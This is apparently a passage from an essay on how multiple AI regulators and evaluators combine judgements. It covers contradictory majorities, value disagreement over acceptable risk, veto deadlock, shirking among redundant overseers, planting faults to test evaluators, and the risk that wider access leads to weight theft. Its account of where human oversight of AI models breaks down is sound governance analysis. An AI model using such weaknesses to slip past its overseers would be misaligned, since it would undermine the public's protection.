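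1. The procedure accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's views are consistent and complete.
2. It treats all members alike.
3. It treats all claims alike, so the group's view of a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No such procedure can guarantee that the group takes a position on every claim, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its positions.

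The table is enough to prove this for three members. Under the second and third conditions, only the number of votes for a claim can determine whether the group accepts it. Three claims have two votes each: that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that the regulators should allow it. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects the claim that regulators should allow the model, so it must accept blocking it. But blocking it implies that the model is dangerous, which the group has rejected because that claim also has only two votes.

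### Ways round the problem

Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. The regulators could vote only on the two findings and let the law determine the rest. They would then block the model. Or they could vote only on whether to block it. They would then allow it, but could not give the public reasons that a majority shares.

The choice affects accuracy. If each regulator is right about each finding 80% of the time and errors are independent, voting on the findings blocks 80% of the models that should be blocked under the law, while voting on the outcome blocks 70%. Voting on the findings also wrongly blocks 9% of dangerous models that have adequate safeguards, compared with 7% for voting on the outcome.

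Voting on findings can also produce a decision that nobody wants. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-thirds majority, so voting on the findings approves it. Members may also disagree about which claims are the findings and which is the conclusion.

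Another solution is to let one member settle any contradiction, subject to appeal. This works, but it makes the members less equal, and equality may have been the reason for having several bodies.

The group could instead require a larger majority. With *k* connected claims, it avoids contradictions if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. For the regulators' three claims, that is more than two-thirds, which means all three regulators, or seven members of a panel of nine. Many claims will then get too few votes to be accepted or rejected, and the group will have no view on them.

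*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting avoids this problem if the members can stand in a row so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Regulators who differ only in how cautious they are might line up this way. B and C do not, because B worries about the model and C about its safeguards. So choosing overseers for their different perspectives, which reduces shared errors, may make contradictory majorities more common.

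### When the disagreement is about values

Regulators can also agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Imagine that all three put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year. The first would accept up to 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 100,000 and the third 1 in a million. More testing will not resolve this disagreement. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that the question has a correct answer.

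The decision rule here determines whose values prevail. If any one regulator can block, the limit is 1 in a million. If a majority decides, it is 1 in 100,000, and if all must agree to block, it is 1 in 1,000. Under the first rule, a single new regulator with very strict views would set the limit for everyone, even if most of the public disagreed.

A third option can leave the majority with no stable preference at all. Suppose the regulators may also limit a model to vetted organisations:

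| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | Full release | Limited release | Block |
| Regulator B | Limited release | Block | Full release |
| Regulator C | Block | Full release | Limited release |

C might hold this view because it would rather everyone had a powerful model than only a privileged few. Two of the three prefer full release to limited release, two prefer limited release to blocking, and two prefer blocking to full release. If they vote on two options first and put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the result. Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of modest conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail.

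AI researchers face a related problem when they train models on the preferences of people who disagree. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) reviews proposals for models that offer several reasonable answers, adapt to different perspectives or reflect the spread of opinion in a population. These proposals can work for a chatbot, which can give different users different answers, but they are little help in deciding on a release that exposes everyone to the same risk.

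Mushkani also distinguishes between a system producing varied outputs and people having a say in the procedure behind them. In one project he examines, people from 30 community organisations suggested 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the project turned their judgements into training targets by majority vote. Many comparisons remained neutral, and Mushkani suggests some may have reflected real ambiguity or disagreement that a forced choice would hide. He wants the people affected to be able to supply opinions and also to challenge the categories and the method of combining judgements. His framework for checking whether they can is preliminary, and nobody has validated it as a scoring tool.

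Disagreement over acceptable risk is therefore a better reason to have one legitimate procedure than to have several judges who each apply their own limit. A legislature could set the limit after hearing from people with different values, and several technical bodies could then test whether a model meets it. Voters could remove the legislators if they thought the limit was wrong.

The division between values and facts is imperfect. A tester who counts only deaths as harm has made a value judgement, so people also need a way to challenge how testers define harm. An appeals process can provide that without a second regulator. But a single procedure can repeatedly ignore a minority's interests, which is a reason to give the minority seats on the deciding body or rights that a majority cannot override.

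### Deadlock and shared responsibility

A rule that requires wide agreement before anyone can act may lead to no action. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultant's white paper that recommended at least seven committees and review bodies for organisations adopting AI. If seven bodies must all approve a project, and each independently approves 90% of sound projects, only 48% of sound projects will get through. If the bodies also meet monthly and act one after another, approval may take more than half a year. The post is about committees inside organisations, but the same arithmetic applies to separate regulators that each have a veto.

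It also warns that shared responsibility weakens scrutiny, since each committee can assume another has looked carefully. After a disaster, each can blame the others. This is an old argument for a single line of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts that Herman Finer, in a debate with Carl Friedrich in the early 1940s, argued that democratic accountability requires clear lines of command and control.

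Separate bodies can avoid much of this if each publishes its own verdict and reasons before seeing the others'. The public can then tell who cleared a model that later did harm. A deadline helps with deadlock, as long as the law specifies what happens if the bodies miss it.

A government could also use one rule for pausing a release and another for blocking it. For example, any of the three bodies in the first table could pause a release for 30 days while it shows the others its evidence, and a majority would then decide whether to block it. If each body that missed the danger changes its mind half the time, 3.2% of dangerous models are released, compared with 10.4% under a simple majority. If false alarms persuade nobody, the bodies still block only 2.8% of safe models, though they delay 27.1%.

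### Why each overseer may do less

Landau's arithmetic assumes that adding an office does not change how hard the others work. But *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy may be less reliable because its members leave the work to one another.

Suppose a thorough check of a model is worth 10 to every regulator, whoever carries it out, and takes effort worth 2 from the regulator that does it. A lone regulator always checks. Two regulators that cannot coordinate will each be tempted to skip the work. If they behave alike, each skips 20% of the time, because a 20% chance that the other skips makes the expected benefit of checking equal to the effort. Nobody then checks 4% of the time. With three regulators, this rises to 9%, and with ten, to 17%. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes the same effect in legislatures, where several reviewers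 who each pay attention only some of the time can do worse than one.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a politician who chooses how many agencies to give a task, when the agencies may want different policies from the politician. Extra agencies can help when none of them shares the politician's aims. They help less if even one agency comes close to sharing those aims, and then several agencies may achieve less than one because each relies on the others. A politician who can take the task away from a disappointing agency may not need a second one.

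The remedy for shirking is to make each regulator answer for its own work. In the example, a regulator that loses more than 2 by skipping a check will carry it out whatever the others do. Planting faults for regulators to find could create that penalty, since the public would see which regulators missed them.

### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A shared cause can defeat them all, as when one guard secretly works for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. An AI developer might likewise train a more dangerous model because it trusts four assessors to catch any problem. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan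 (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported the first two reasons but not overconfidence.

How much shirking matters depends on a number nobody knows. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result changes if each added guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15%, or 5%, of its current level. Working through these assumptions gives the following chances that at least one guard is effective:

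| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible, because many sites around the world rely on large guard forces. He adds that people can be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, an evaluator afraid of losing access to a developer might speak more freely if it knew that another evaluator would report the same fault. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to measure the effect of adding guards. The same method would suit AI oversight. A government could plant faults and compare how well evaluators perform alone and alongside others.

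### Scarce experts and wider access

New oversight bodies need staff. Bunn reports some evidence that American nuclear plants rushed to hire guards after 2001, with weaker background checks and less training, while sites competed for the same recruits. AI evaluators are much scarcer than guards, so a government that creates several bodies at once may end up with weak ones.

Splitting a small group of experts can reduce missed dangers, depending on how the resulting bodies combine their decisions. Suppose that six experts working together miss 20% of dangerous models, while each of three pairs misses 50%, with independent errors. If any pair can block a release, the three pairs together miss 12.5%. If the majority decides, they miss 50%, which is worse than keeping the six together. However, letting any pair block a release would cause more false alarms than majority rule.

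The experts might also do more good elsewhere. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from safety engineering, redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and it is usually better to remove the hazard. For AI, that could mean keeping dangerous virology data out of a model's training instead of paying a third team to test what the model learned from it. This works only for hazards already identified, and testing is one way to identify them.

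Each new body also gives more people access to secrets. If ten people can copy a model's weights and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of a theft is about 1%. With four organisations of ten people each, it is about 4%.

Bunn's reply to Sagan about disloyal guards applies here. A larger group has enough people to require that nobody handles anything critical alone, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people to be present. If copying the weights takes two people acting together, and people turn disloyal independently, the chance that the 40 include two thieves is about 0.08%, far lower than the risk from ten people who can each act alone. The rule does less to protect secrets that one person can remember, such as the model's design.
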